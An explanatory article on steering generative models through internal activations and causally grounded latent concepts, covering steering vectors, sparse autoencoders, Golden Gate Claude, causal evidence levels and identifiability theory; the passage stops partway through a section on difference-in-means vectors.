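# Steering Generative Models Through Causally Grounded Latent Concepts: How It Works, How Reliable It Is and Where It Fails

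## Background: changing a model's output from the inside

Steering controls a generative model, a neural network that produces text, images or video, by changing the numbers it computes on the way to its output. It leaves the user's request unchanged, along with the model's weights, which are the numbers it learned in training. Researchers look for a pattern in the internal numbers that represents a property such as politeness or fur texture, and strengthen or weaken that pattern while the model runs. They call such a property a latent concept when the internal numbers represent it but no input or output names it. Much of the interest in steering is in fine-grained control, which means changing one property without changing the others. In *Beyond the Black Box*, Kong, Xie and colleagues (2025) claim that concepts with a proven causal basis allow this, for example changing a cat's eyes without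 altering the rest of its face.

The best-known demonstration of steering dates from May 2024. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude language models, had found a pattern inside Claude 3 Sonnet that becomes active when text or images concern the Golden Gate Bridge. For 24 hours, it let the public talk to a copy of the model with that pattern turned up. According to Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude*, this copy advised people with $10 to spend to drive across the bridge and pay the toll. It wrote a love story about a car that can't wait to cross the bridge on a foggy day, and when asked what it looked like, it described the bridge. Willison (2024) reports in *Golden Gate Claude* that the model's first suggested name for a pet pelican was "Golden Gate".

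Control was strong, since steering moved the target on nearly every prompt. Specificity, the degree to which steering changes the target and leaves everything else as it was, was poor. For example, the bridge was irrelevant to what the pelican's owner needed. Anthropic described the intervention as "a precise, surgical change", which is fair in that the researchers altered one unit among millions, but the effects on the output were broad. The settings in this line of work were also extreme. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, the research behind the demonstration, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) held the bridge pattern at ten times the highest value they had observed, so the episode does not establish how specific weaker steering would be.

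### Activations in language and image models

A language model cuts its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and converts each token into a long list of numbers. The lists then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer computes an update, partly by drawing in information from other tokens, and adds it to what was there before:

$$h^{l+1} = h^l + F_l(h^l)$$

$h^l$ stands for the lists at layer $l$ and $F_l$ for the computation in that layer. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream, and the list for one token at one layer is an activation. Each activation has 1,600 numbers in GPT-2-XL, one of the models used in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (Turner, Thiergart and colleagues, 2023). After the last layer, the model converts the sum into probabilities for the next token. Later layers work on the sum, so anything a researcher adds to it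 at one layer also reaches every later layer.

A text-to-image diffusion model starts from random noise and removes some of it at each of a series of steps, called timesteps, until a picture remains. Timesteps are numbered downwards, from high numbers for the noisy early steps to low numbers for the nearly clean late ones. Some models need few steps. *One-Step is Enough* (Surkov, Wendler and colleagues, 2024) studied SDXL Turbo, which makes an image in one to four steps, compared with 20 in its runs of the ordinary SDXL model. Inside the network, an activation belongs to a patch of the image instead of a token. The blocks examined in that paper work on a grid of 16 by 16 patches. Each block takes account of the text prompt and adds its update to a running sum, much as a language model's layer does.

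With an image model, a researcher can therefore also choose the patch and the timestep. The timestep matters because the broad layout of a picture tends to emerge while it is still noisy, and fine detail comes late. Kong and colleagues tested this on images for 10,000 text prompts by switching off the most active concept unit at one timestep at a time. They measured the change with LPIPS, which scores how different two images look to a viewer and is zero for identical images. The average score was 0.220 at timestep 899, 0.020 at 500 and 0.002 at 100.

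### Concepts as directions

An activation with 1,600 numbers is a point in a space of 1,600 dimensions, and most steering rests on the assumption that a concept corresponds to a direction in that space. The name for this is the linear representation hypothesis. If it holds, making an output more polite means moving the activation some distance along the politeness direction:

$$h' = h + a \cdot v$$

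Here $h$ is the activation the model computed, $v$ is the steering vector, a direction that represents the concept, and $a$ is the steering strength. The model continues its computation with $h'$ in place of $h$. A negative $a$ steers away from the concept. Turner and colleagues obtained one such vector by running the model on "Love" and on "Hate" and subtracting the "Hate" activations from the "Love" activations. With that vector added, the model continued a sentence beginning "I hate you because" as a declaration of love. For images, Surkov and colleagues let the strength vary from patch to patch, so a user can paint a region and add the concept only there.

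Why would a push along one direction disturb anything else? Part of the answer is crowding. Templeton and colleagues work with a second assumption, the superposition hypothesis, according to which a network stores more concepts than it has dimensions by giving them directions that are almost, though not quite, at right angles. Suppose $u$ is the direction of some other concept, and $u$ and $v$ both have length one. Taking the component of the steered activation along $u$ gives

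$$u \cdot h' = u \cdot h + a\,(u \cdot v)$$

If the two directions were perpendicular, the last term would be zero and the other concept would not move. With an overlap of 0.1 and a strength of 10, it moves by 1. Researchers call it entanglement when moving one concept also moves another. Geometric overlap is one source of entanglement, and its effect grows with the strength of the push.

### Sparse autoencoders

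A concept can also take the form of a unit, something that is either off or on to some degree. The model's own neurons are poor candidates, since a typical neuron is active in several unrelated contexts. Many researchers therefore train a second network, a sparse autoencoder (SAE), to re-describe the activations in terms of a large dictionary of units, of which only a few are active at a time. Templeton and colleagues built theirs in two steps. An encoder takes an activation $x$ and computes a value for each unit $i$:

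$$f_i(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(w_i \cdot x + b_i)$$

ReLU replaces negative values with zero, so a unit is either silent or positively active. A decoder then tries to rebuild the activation as a weighted sum, in which each unit contributes its own direction $d_i$ in proportion to its value:

$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

Each unit together with its direction is a feature. The weights $w_i$, the offsets $b_i$ and $b$ and the directions $d_i$ all come out of training, which minimises

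$$\|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)\,\|d_i\|$$

The first term is the reconstruction loss, the squared error of the rebuilt activation. The second penalizes activity, with $\lambda$ setting the strength of the penalty, and pushes most units to zero. The penalty includes the length of $d_i$ because training could otherwise reduce it by shrinking the values and lengthening the directions to match. Surkov and colleagues enforced sparsity more directly, with an SAE that keeps only a fixed number of the largest values, 160 out of 5,120 in their best version.

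Templeton and colleagues trained three dictionaries on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token. The activations rebuilt from these features accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the originals, so the features missed up to 35% of it. In the largest dictionary, about 65% of the features were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens.

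Templeton and colleagues steer a model by clamping a feature, which means holding it at a chosen value $c$ whatever the encoder computed. The sum then changes by $(c - f_i(x))\,d_i$, so clamping amounts to adding a steering vector, as in the earlier formula, with a strength that depends on the input. Their experiments with a feature for errors in computer code show that a feature can influence the output as well as detect something in the input. When they clamped it high on correct code, the model produced an error message. When they clamped it to a large negative value on code with a bug, the model gave the result that the code would have had without the bug.

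The name of a feature is still an interpretation. Templeton and colleagues had another Claude model rate how well texts matched the label "Golden Gate Bridge". The texts that activated the feature most strongly matched very well, while weaker activation also occurred with other San Francisco landmarks. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a critique posted on GreaterWrong, objects that the median text activating the feature was rated irrelevant to the bridge. Templeton and colleagues consider the weakest activations not especially meaningful and stress that the strongest ones affect the output most. That answer is reasonable for steering at high strength, but it leaves open what the feature contributes at ordinary levels. Anthropic also found features for two other San Francisco sights, Alcatraz Island and Ghirardelli Square, near it in the dictionary.

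### How steering differs from prompting and fine-tuning

Prompting changes a model's input, and fine-tuning changes its weights through further training. Steering leaves both unchanged. Braun (2025) explains in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* that steering usually needs less data than fine-tuning, takes little compute to apply, and can be combined with a prompt. Switching it off restores the original model. The drawback, and the subject of Braun's thesis, is that the same steering vector can work well on one input and have no effect, or the opposite of the intended effect, on another.

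Turner and colleagues conjecture that steering can also produce outputs that no prompt can. For example, a model might have learnt to imitate eloquent poets and awkward mathematicians. Eloquent mathematics would be improbable given its training data, so perhaps no prompt would elicit it, but adding a vector to the activations might trigger both abilities at once. Their toxicity measurements do not establish this. On OPT, a language model with 6.7 billion parameters, toxicity averaged 0.134 without any intervention, 0.112 with a steering vector and 0.200 with a prompting method whose figures they took from earlier work. The vector made the text somewhat less fluent, and the prompting method made it much less fluent. OPT was not trained to follow instructions, so the comparison is weak evidence about prompting a current chat model.

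### Two tests of fine-grained control

To support a claim of fine-grained control, an experiment has to show that steering changes the target and leaves everything else the same. Any untargeted change in the output or in the model's abilities is a side effect. Checking the target is easier because the experimenter knows what to look for. There is no complete list of what else might change, so every experiment checks only part of it.

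Turner and colleagues ran both tests with a vector for weddings. They sampled 300,000 web documents, half of them related to weddings, and compared how well GPT-2-XL predicted the sentences with and without the vector. Steering improved prediction on wedding-related sentences and preserved it on unrelated ones. When the model wrote its own text, steering at the best layer raised the share of completions containing wedding words from about 2% to over 90%. The vector passed both tests by these measures, but a prediction score on existing text doesn't measure whether the steered model keeps to the user's subject when it writes, which the Golden Gate copy of Claude failed to do.

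For images, Surkov and colleagues score each test numerically. They generate two pictures from the same noise and nearly the same prompt, such as a cute little pig and a cute little bunny, and transfer features from the pig's generation into the bunny's. CLIP, a model that scores how well an image fits a text, measures whether the edited picture fits the pig prompt better, and LPIPS measures how much it differs from the original bunny picture. Neither score means much alone, because an edit that does nothing has a perfect LPIPS score and an entirely new picture of a pig could score well on CLIP. Even together they are coarse, because LPIPS also counts the change that the user wanted.

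### Origins

Turner and colleagues trace the idea to image generators of 2016, in which researchers shifted the internal code along a direction for smiling, and to earlier arithmetic on word vectors. By about 2020 such edits were common in generative adversarial networks (GANs), which turn a random list of numbers into a picture in one pass. Härkönen, Hertzmann and colleagues (2020), in *GANSpace*, found directions without any labels by computing the axes along which a GAN's internal codes vary most. They moved a code $w$ to $w' = w + Vx$, where $V$ holds the axes and $x$ the settings of a row of sliders. Some directions were entangled, so one slider changed several things. Making a car sportier also put an open road behind it, and turning a dog's head often opened its mouth, plausibly because these things appeared together in the training photographs. A slider that added wrinkles to adult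 faces had no significant effect on a child's. *Probing Perceptual Priors of MLLMs via Gibbs Sampling with Interpretable Generative Controls* (2026) gives entanglement as one reason for replacing these directions with newer controls for diffusion models. In language models, some earlier methods needed a new optimisation for every vector; in 2023 Turner and colleagues computed theirs by subtraction. The same year Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023), in *Representation Engineering*, both read and controlled concepts such as honesty inside a model, and reported a gain of 18.1 percentage points on TruthfulQA, a test of truthful answers. The survey *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (2025) defines the field by those two steps. Templeton and colleagues scaled SAEs from a one-layer model to Claude 3 Sonnet in May 2024, and that October Surkov and colleagues published what they describe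 as the first study of SAEs in text-to-image diffusion models. Features from SDXL Turbo's one-step process also worked in its four-step version and in ordinary SDXL, without further training. Kong and colleagues start from these SAE methods, which they find lack theoretical guarantees, and try to supply them.

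## What makes a concept causally grounded

A latent concept is causally grounded when a proof, or evidence from interventions, establishes that it is a variable in the process that produces the output. An intervention sets or changes an internal value and records what follows, whereas observation only reads the value. A steering experiment is an intervention, but alone it usually does not show that a concept is causally grounded. Beyond claiming that steering works, Kong and colleagues hold that certain units inside an image model correspond one to one to the true concepts behind the images, and that this correspondence lets a user change one concept without changing the others.

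### Association, intervention and counterfactual

The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorted causal questions into three levels by the evidence needed to answer them. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, apply these levels to research on the internal workings of language models. Their running example is a model's refusal to answer harmful requests.

Association is the lowest level. Suppose a researcher has many prompts, each labelled by whether the model refused ($y=1$) or complied ($y=0$), and has recorded the model's internal representation $h$ for each. If knowing $h$ helps to predict refusal, then

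$$p(y \mid h) \neq p(y)$$

and the researcher can read refusal off that layer. It does not follow that the layer does anything to bring refusal about. Some earlier layer might compute another concept that affects both $h$ and the refusal, and then $h$ would predict refusal without influencing it.

At the level of intervention, the researcher replaces $h$ with a chosen value $\tilde h$, lets the model carry on from there, and compares

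$$p(y \mid do(h := \tilde h)) \quad \text{with} \quad p(y)$$

The symbol $do$ marks a value that someone has set, rather than one that occurred on its own. A difference shows only that changing this layer changes refusal on the prompts tested. The layer may not contain the refusal mechanism, and the effect may not carry over to new ways of attacking the model.

A counterfactual question is about a single case, such as whether a model that complied with an attacker's prompt would have refused it if $h$ had been different. A researcher can run the same prompt again with an altered $h$, and Joshi and colleagues accept that this supports a claim about that one run. Extending the claim to other inputs requires a structural model, which specifies which variables depend on which and what stays fixed while $h$ changes. They list it as an open question when such reruns amount to true counterfactuals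 in a language model.

Evidence from one level does not support a claim at a higher one, and these levels are easily confused in work with SAEs. Training an SAE and testing a feature's label yield only associations, whereas clamping the feature is an intervention. Neither kind of evidence establishes that the features are the model's own concepts, and Joshi and colleagues cite earlier work in which automatic labelling scored well even on random structure. In a pilot study, they reviewed 186 claims in 50 papers and found that about half could be read as stronger than the evidence behind them. That count depends on treating verbs such as "encodes" as causal claims, so it measures loose wording rather than false findings.

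### A handle or a variable

Suppose a model becomes more polite the harder a researcher pushes along a vector $v$. The experiment has established that

$$p(y \mid do(h := h + a\,v))$$

changes with the strength $a$. Joshi and colleagues call such a vector a control handle. Researchers often go on to write that the model represents politeness, which is a different claim: that $v$ corresponds to an internal variable through which the model itself computes how polite to be. There can be a handle without a variable. A person can move a car by pushing it, and learns nothing about the engine.

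Joshi and colleagues give three reasons why the inference fails. The vector may carry several concepts at once, other vectors may work equally well, and the effect may come from a shortcut that happens to work on the tested prompts. The first problem is the most damaging for fine-grained control, because a vector that raises politeness and formality together works well for raising politeness but can't change politeness alone.

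Most steering experiments also test only whether a change is sufficient to produce an effect. Anthropic's Golden Gate demonstration showed that turning up one feature is enough to bring the bridge into almost any conversation. It did not show whether Claude needs that feature to talk about the bridge when a user asks about San Francisco. The researchers went further with the code-error feature, turning it down as well as up. Joshi and colleagues endorse testing in both directions but note that this still leaves open whether other pathways could produce the same effect.

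Evidence that the vector's effect transfers to other kinds of input and stays confined to a limited part of the activation space could support the stronger claim that the vector corresponds to a real variable in the model's computation. Interventions on the vector should also combine with the rest of the computation as they would for a real variable. One way to test this is to swap internal values between two inputs and see whether the output changes as it should if the variable is real.

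Joshi and colleagues discuss a pragmatic view, which they attribute to Neel Nanda and others, that a method should be judged by its results on practical tasks that stand in for the final goal. On this view, a concept that steers the model well might not need causal grounding. They reply that success on a stand-in task is informative only if whatever produced it also holds elsewhere, and they cite cases in which it did not. Edits to a model's knowledge failed when the question was paraphrased, and classifiers trained on SAE features failed on new kinds of data. These cases are a good reason to want more than successful steering on test tasks before relying on a concept in an untested setting. They give less reason to think that causal theory supplies what is missing because, as Joshi and colleagues acknowledge, nobody has yet validated their causal framework by predicting failures in advance.

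### Several directions with the same effect

Different steering vectors can work equally well. Suppose an activation has only two numbers, and the output depends only on their sum $h_1 + h_2$. Adding either $(1, 0)$ or $(0, 1)$ to the activation raises the sum by 1, although the two vectors are at right angles. Their difference, $(-1, 1)$, leaves the output unchanged. Adding any multiple $\beta$ of this difference to $(1, 0)$ gives $(1-\beta, \beta)$, so infinitely many steering vectors have exactly the same effect on the output.

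Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, extend this to language models. For small pushes, they approximate the effect of steering on the logits, the raw scores of the possible next tokens, by

$$o(h + a\,v) \approx o(h) + a\,J v$$

The Jacobian $J$ is a table of how much each logit changes when each number in the activation changes slightly. Its null space contains every direction $v_0$ with $J v_0 = 0$. Since $J(v + v_0) = Jv$, the vectors $v$ and $v + v_0$ produce the same output, so nobody can tell from the output which is the concept's real direction. The steering vector is therefore not identifiable, meaning that the data and stated assumptions leave more than one possible answer, even if answers that differ only by harmless relabelling count as the same.

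The argument follows from its assumptions, one of which is that $J$ has a null space. A language model has many more possible tokens than an activation has numbers, so there may be no direction that $J$ maps to zero. Venkatesh and Kurapath rely on evidence that most directions have very little effect. Their proof also assumes that the null space is the same for all prompts, although $J$ depends on the prompt.

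They tested the idea on two openly available chat models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, with five traits: formality, politeness, sentiment, truthfulness and agreeableness. For each trait, they computed $v$ as the difference in average activations over 50 pairs of contrasting prompts. They then added a random vector of length one perpendicular to $v$, steered with the sum, and had classifiers score the texts for the trait. They measured the difference with Cohen's $d$, the gap between two averages divided by the spread of the scores, and counted anything below 0.2 as negligible. Over ten random vectors per trait, $d$ averaged 0.119 for Llama and 0.131 for Qwen. A vector of length one is a small addition if $v$ is long, so this result alone is not very surprising.

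Venkatesh and Kurapath computed the steering vector in two ways, by subtracting averages and by taking the direction in which the activations varied most. The cosine between the two vectors, which is 1 for identical directions, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones, ranged from −0.54 to 0.32. The trait scores nevertheless differed little between the two methods, with $d$ always below 0.27. For sentiment in Llama, the vectors pointed in partly opposite directions (−0.54), yet $d$ was 0.19. This could mean that many directions control sentiment equally well, or that neither vector had much effect on sentiment. Distinguishing between these explanations requires knowing the size of each vector's own effect.

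Some other results fit the theory badly. When Venkatesh and Kurapath varied the topic and genre of the prompts, $d$ reached about 0.7 for truthfulness and agreeableness on the original kind of prompt, far above their own threshold. They attribute this to variance in the classifiers, but a larger spread should by itself lower $d$, because the spread is its denominator. The logits are also evidence against exact equivalence, because adding a perpendicular vector would barely move them if the model ignored that direction. Steering Qwen towards formality moved the logits by a distance of 43.7, and adding a perpendicular vector as long as $v$ moved them a further 40.9. For truthfulness, the distances were 113.1 and 118.2.

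Venkatesh and Kurapath measure how far the logits shift when they add a vector perpendicular to $v$, and divide this by the shift when they replace $v$ with a random vector of the same length. They find ratios of 0.47 to 0.73. But in thousands of dimensions a random vector is almost perpendicular to $v$, so the replacement moves the activation about $\sqrt{2}$ times as far as the addition does. We would expect a ratio near 0.71 from a model equally sensitive in every direction, and all five ratios for Qwen lie between 0.67 and 0.73.

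Venkatesh and Kurapath's estimate of the size of the null space has a similar problem. They count the directions in which activations vary appreciably across 200 prompts (about 60 out of 4,096 in Llama) and treat the rest as inert. But how much activations vary along a direction may not match how strongly later layers respond to it, and they acknowledge that they did not verify that it does.

Different steering vectors can get similar scores for a trait while changing the model's other predictions by different amounts. This claim is weaker than saying the vectors produce identical outputs, but it is still a problem for fine-grained control, because researchers can't use a politeness score to tell which of several politeness vectors leaves the other predictions unchanged.

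### Why concepts cannot be recovered without assumptions

Could a better method find the true concepts from the data alone? Statisticians have long known that without further assumptions it can't. Moran and Aragam (2026), in *Towards Interpretable Deep Generative Models via Causal Representation Learning*, review the reasons, starting with factor analysis. In this classical technique, a few hidden factors $z$ produce many observed measurements $x$:

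$$x = Bz + \varepsilon$$

Suppose the measurements equal $Bz + \varepsilon$, where $z$ holds the factors, $B$ is a table of how strongly each factor affects each measurement, and $\varepsilon$ is noise. Suppose also that the factors are independent and follow the standard bell curve. Now replace $z$ by $\tilde z = P^\top z$ and $B$ by $\tilde B = BP$, where $P$ is a rotation. The two changes cancel, since $\tilde B \tilde z = BPP^\top z = Bz$, and the rotated factors are still independent and follow the same bell curve, so both descriptions fit every possible data set equally well. With two factors, say size and brightness, a rotation by 45 degrees gives one new factor in which they rise together and another in which one rises as the other falls.

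Generative models are usually nonlinear, which makes matters worse. If $x = f(z) + \varepsilon$, any invertible transformation $m$ gives another description of the same data:

$$x = f(m^{-1}(m(z))) + \varepsilon$$

The new factors, $m(z)$, can blend the old ones in any reversible way. Requiring the factors to be statistically independent doesn't prevent this. Moran and Aragam trace this result to Hyvärinen and Pajunen's 1999 work on separating mixed signals, and say that Locatello and colleagues brought it to machine-learning researchers' attention in 2019.

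An ordinary autoencoder has the same defect. Joshi and colleagues point out that if an encoder $r$ and a decoder $q$ reconstruct the data well, then so do $a^{-1} \circ r$ and $q \circ a$ for any invertible $a$, though with units that mean something different. An SAE's penalty on activity rules out many of these alternatives, because mixing a sparse set of units generally makes it less sparse. But several different sparse dictionaries can still reach nearly the same training loss, so a low loss doesn't prove that a dictionary contains the right concepts.

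The remedy is to make assumptions about the factors or how they produce data, or to collect data under varied conditions. Moran and Aragam describe many such assumptions. One is anchor features, where each factor has some measurements that depend on it alone, and no rotation can preserve that pattern. The weaker subset condition requires only that no factor affects every measurement that another factor affects. Both assumptions work by making the pattern of connections between factors and measurements distinctive, and Kong and colleagues use the same idea.

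Recovering the factors does not show which ones cause which. If two factors depend on each other, their joint probability can be written as $p(z_1)\,p(z_2 \mid z_1)$ or as $p(z_2)\,p(z_1 \mid z_2)$, and the observations fit a graph in which the first causes the second as well as they fit the reverse. Identifiable factors may also mean nothing to a human reader. For example, principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variation, gives a definite answer that is often hard to interpret.

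### A model in which the parts cause the whole

Kong and colleagues begin with an unusual view of how concepts depend on each other. In most hierarchical models, general concepts cause more particular ones. The concept "bicycle", for example, causes wheels, a frame and handlebars. Such models treat the parts as independent once the whole is given, so they may place the wheels apart from the frame. Preventing this requires adding arrows among the parts, which crowds the graph.

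Kong and colleagues turn the arrows around. In their selection model the parts are the parents and the whole is their effect:

$$V_l := g(V_{l+1})$$

$V_l$ stands for the concepts at level $l$, with smaller numbers for more abstract levels, and $g$ maps the parts at the next level down to the whole. A picture counts as a bicycle only if its wheels, frame and handlebars are in the right arrangement. Looking only at bicycles therefore selects for certain arrangements, and this selection makes the wheels and frame dependent even without a causal arrow between them. Similarly, if two people flip coins and report only the rounds in which the coins match, each coin perfectly predicts the other in the reported rounds, although neither influences the other.

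The argument for this picture is causal minimality, the principle that the true causal model is the simplest one that can explain the data. For visual concepts, Kong and colleagues take simplicity to mean few connections. Selection needs fewer connections to explain how parts are coordinated, so they consider it the better description of natural images. The principle is an assumption about the world that the mathematics does not guarantee.

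Generation follows the arrows of the causal graph in reverse. It starts with the text prompt, then produces the most abstract visual concepts given the text, then more detailed concepts given those, and finally the image. Kong and colleagues match this order to the timesteps of a diffusion model, from early to late.

### The guarantee and its conditions

The theorem's guarantee is component-wise identifiability. Let $Z$ be the true concepts and $\hat Z$ the learned units. There must be a reordering $\pi$ and invertible functions $h_i$ such that for every $i$

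$$\hat Z_i = h_i(Z_{\pi(i)})$$

Each learned unit then depends on exactly one true concept. The units may come in any order, and a unit may measure its concept on a stretched or reversed scale, but it cannot mix concepts, as in $\hat Z_1 = Z_1 + Z_2$. Changing one unit therefore changes only one concept at that level. The concepts below it also change, since a different cat's face normally has different eyes.

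The theorem places four conditions on the process that really produced the data:

1. **Informativeness.** The concepts at each level, together with independent leftover variation, determine the image through a smooth map with a smooth inverse. In principle, therefore, one could recover the concepts from the image. If two settings of the concepts gave the same picture, no method could tell them apart.
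2. **Smooth density.** The probability of the detailed concepts, given the more abstract ones, varies smoothly. This is a technical requirement that lets the proof take derivatives.
3. **Sufficient variability.** The whole must affect its parts in enough different ways. For a whole $Z$ with $n$ parents $\tilde z$, let $w(\tilde z, z)$ be the list of slopes of $\log p(\tilde z \mid z)$, one slope for each parent. There must be $n+1$ values of $Z$ for which the $n$ differences $w(\tilde z, z^{(k)}) - w(\tilde z, z^{(0)})$ are linearly independent, meaning that none is a combination of the others.
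4. **Sparse connectivity.** For every parent concept there is some set of its children whose only common parent is that concept. This is where causal minimality enters.

With two parents, differences of $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$ satisfy sufficient variability because the whole can shift each part separately, while $(1, 1)$ and $(2, 2)$ violate it because the parts always shift together. The whole also needs at least three values in this case, so a concept that is only present or absent cannot satisfy the condition.

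The learned model has lighter obligations. It must be informative and smooth, generate the same distribution of images as the true process, and obey a bound on its connections:

$$n(\mathrm{Pa}(\hat Z)) \le n(\mathrm{Pa}(Z))$$

$\mathrm{Pa}$ denotes the set of parents and $n$ its size, so no learned concept may have more parents than the true concept it corresponds to. If these conditions all hold, every level of visual concepts is component-wise identifiable. In practice nobody knows the true number of parents, so a researcher can encourage sparsity but can't check whether the bound is met.

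### Sparse connectivity on a small graph

Kong and colleagues illustrate the sparsity condition with a knight and a horse that always appear together. Suppose that the wholes are kinds of scene. "Joust" has the parents knight and horse, "banquet" has only knight, and "pasture" has only horse. To isolate the knight, take joust and banquet and ask which parents they share:

$$\{\text{knight}, \text{horse}\} \cap \{\text{knight}\} = \{\text{knight}\}$$

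Joust and pasture isolate the horse in the same way. Both concepts satisfy the condition, and a model that meets the theorem's other requirements must learn them separately. (Joust has two parents, so it also needs three values, say no joust, a joust at a trot and a joust at full gallop.)

Without the banquets and pastures, every scene contains both a knight and a horse. Any set of scenes then has both knight and horse as common parents. Any invertible blend of the two explains the data equally well, and the model learns a single fused concept, a mounted knight. Steering that concept can't remove the horse and keep the knight. Joshi and colleagues describe the same problem for text, where a method that learns from changes in sentiment and topic cannot separate them if they always change together.

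If we remove only the pastures, joust and banquet still isolate the knight, but the horse's only child is now joust, which it shares with the knight. A learned horse unit could then contain some knight, for example $\hat Z_2 = \text{horse} + 0.5 \times \text{knight}$, and still fit the data.

| Scenes in the data | Knight | Horse |
|---|---|---|
| Joust, banquet, pasture | Separable | Separable |
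| Joust, banquet | Separable | May contain some knight |
| Joust only | Fused with horse | Fused with knight |

The horse fails in the second row because every scene with a horse also has a knight. This violates the subset condition that Moran and Aragam describe, under which no concept's children may all be children of another concept too. The sparsity condition of Kong and colleagues is the same requirement in a different form. A concept can meet this requirement without ever appearing alone. Suppose we add a lance, and one kind of scene has a knight and a horse, another a horse and a lance, and a third a knight and a lance. Any two kinds of scene share exactly one concept, so all three concepts are separable.

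This is the most useful part of the theorem for steering a model because it links control to the variety of the training data. Eyes and faces, for example, are hard to separate because almost every photograph of a cat's eyes also shows its face. A separate "eye" concept therefore depends on pictures that break this pattern, such as extreme close-ups or faces with closed eyes.

### How the proof works, level by level

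The proof starts with the text, because the text is observed. Call the text $u$, the visual concepts it influences $c$, and all remaining variation $r$. The true model and the learned model, whose variables carry hats, give the same distribution of images for each text. Compare any text $u$ with a reference text $u_0$. The remaining variation doesn't depend on the text, so it cancels, which leaves

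$$\log p(c \mid u) - \log p(c \mid u_0) = \log \hat p(\hat c \mid u) - \log \hat p(\hat c \mid u_0)$$

The right-hand side doesn't involve the learned leftover variables $\hat r$. If one of them, $\hat r_j$, changes slightly, the left-hand side must therefore stay the same:

$$\sum_i \frac{\partial}{\partial c_i}\big[\log p(c \mid u) - \log p(c \mid u_0)\big] \cdot \frac{\partial c_i}{\partial \hat r_j} = 0$$

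Each additional text gives another such equation. Under sufficient variability, there are as many independent equations as concepts in $c$, so every $\partial c_i / \partial \hat r_j$ must be zero. The concepts that the text influences therefore depend only on the learned $\hat c$. This requires at least as many learned concepts as true ones, and the bound on parents rules out any more, so the numbers are equal. Kong and colleagues have now identified the group of concepts belonging to each text variable, but the concepts within a group may still be mixed with each other.

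To separate them, the proof compares groups, first finding the size of each overlap by counting. In the knight example, joust has two parents, banquet has one, and they have two different parents between them, so the overlap has $2 + 1 - 2 = 1$ member. An earlier result by Kong and others then shows that the model has learned the content of each overlap separately from the rest. When connectivity is sparse, suitable overlaps contain only one concept each, so the concepts at the most abstract level are component-wise identifiable.

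Variation in these concepts then identifies the level below, just as variation in the text identified them, and the process repeats down to the finest details. Each step requires the level above to be fully identified, so if a concept near the top is fused, the guarantee no longer holds for the concepts beneath it.

### From the theorem to a working image model

To apply the theorem to Stable Diffusion 1.4, a text-to-image model, Kong and colleagues train an SAE at each of three timesteps, allowing 10 of its 5,120 units to be active at once. For 10,000 samples from a captioned-image dataset, they record which units are among the most active. They then run the PC algorithm, a standard method that infers causal links from statistical independence, on these on-or-off records to produce a graph of units across the three timesteps.

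The theorem limits how many parents a concept has in a causal graph, while the SAE limits how many units are active at once. Kong and colleagues present the SAE's limit as an approximation of the theorem's condition, but a model can satisfy one without satisfying the other. If every image showed a joust, one "mounted knight" unit would give a sparser code than separate units for knight and horse, so pressure towards few active units would favour the fused concept. Conversely, a street scene may contain thirty objects, each with few parents in the graph, and ten active units can't represent them all separately. Discarding information in this way is also hard to reconcile with the requirement that the learned model be informative.

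Inferring causal arrows from unit activity requires further assumptions. The theorem describes continuous visual concepts, whereas the causal search uses only whether a unit was among the most active. The vertical order of the graph comes largely from the decision to match timesteps to levels of abstraction. According to Moran and Aragam, recovering a causal graph among hidden factors generally requires interventions on those factors, with at least one for each even in a simple linear setting. Kong and colleagues avoid some of this difficulty by assuming the order of the levels in their hierarchy from the start.

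Kong and colleagues write that it may not be possible to check directly whether real images meet the conditions, because the process that generates them is unobserved. They argue that the conditions are plausible, since concepts typically have few causes, and cite as indirect support their experiments, in which steering an "eye" unit mostly changed the eyes. Successful interventions like these establish a handle, but Joshi and colleagues' argument shows that a handle can work without being a variable of the model, so good edits can't confirm that the theorem applies. Images made from known concepts would allow a direct check, because a researcher could compare each learned unit with the concept it is supposed to match. In their limitations section, Kong and colleagues leave broader forms of misspecification, where the assumptions are wrong, to future work.

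The best defence of the approach is that control may not need the full guarantee. Kong and colleagues are encouraged by Buchholz and Schölkopf's work on approximate identifiability, which suggests that representations can still be useful when the minimality conditions hold only roughly. Joshi and colleagues make a similar point about language models. Editing a single fact may require each concept to have its own unit, but steering may need only blockwise identifiability, which means isolating a group of related concepts from everything else without separating them from each other. They leave open how weak the guarantee can be before steering becomes unreliable.

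This defence is persuasive for broad control, since someone who wants a friendlier chatbot may not mind if warmth and politeness form one block. It supports much less well the claim that a user can change a cat's eyes and leave the face alone, because a block containing both would satisfy the weaker guarantee and still change both. Approximate separation helps here only if the unwanted change is small at the strength the user needs. A unit that changes the face 2% as much as the eyes is harmless in a slight edit, but its effect on the face may be visible in a drastic one.

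## How the levers are found

Most steering vectors are not supported by a theorem like the one Kong and colleagues prove for images. A researcher collects examples of a concept, records the model's activations on them and computes a direction from those activations. The methods differ in how much labelling they need and in whether they account for the direction's effect on the output. The second difference matters a great deal because a direction that detects a concept very well can be almost useless for making the model produce it.

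### Subtracting averages

The simplest method is difference in means. It needs a set of prompts, each labelled according to whether it contains the concept. The researcher runs the model on all of them, records an activation for each prompt at a chosen layer, and subtracts one average from the other:

$$v = \bar h^{(1)} - \bar h^{(0)}$$

Here $\bar h^{(1)}$ is the average activation over prompts with the concept, and $\bar h^{(0)}$ is the average over prompts without it. The result is one direction for one layer, which *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* (2026) rescales to length one. Turner and colleagues' subtraction of "Hate" from "Love" is the special case with a single prompt on each side.

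Averaging over many prompts removes whatever varies independently of the concept. Suppose that each activation is a sum of contributions, one from the concept (direction $v_c$) and others from properties such as length or topic (directions $u_j$, present in amounts $z_j$). The subtraction then gives

$$v = v_c + \sum_j \left(\bar z_j^{(1)} - \bar z_j^{(0)}\right) u_j$$

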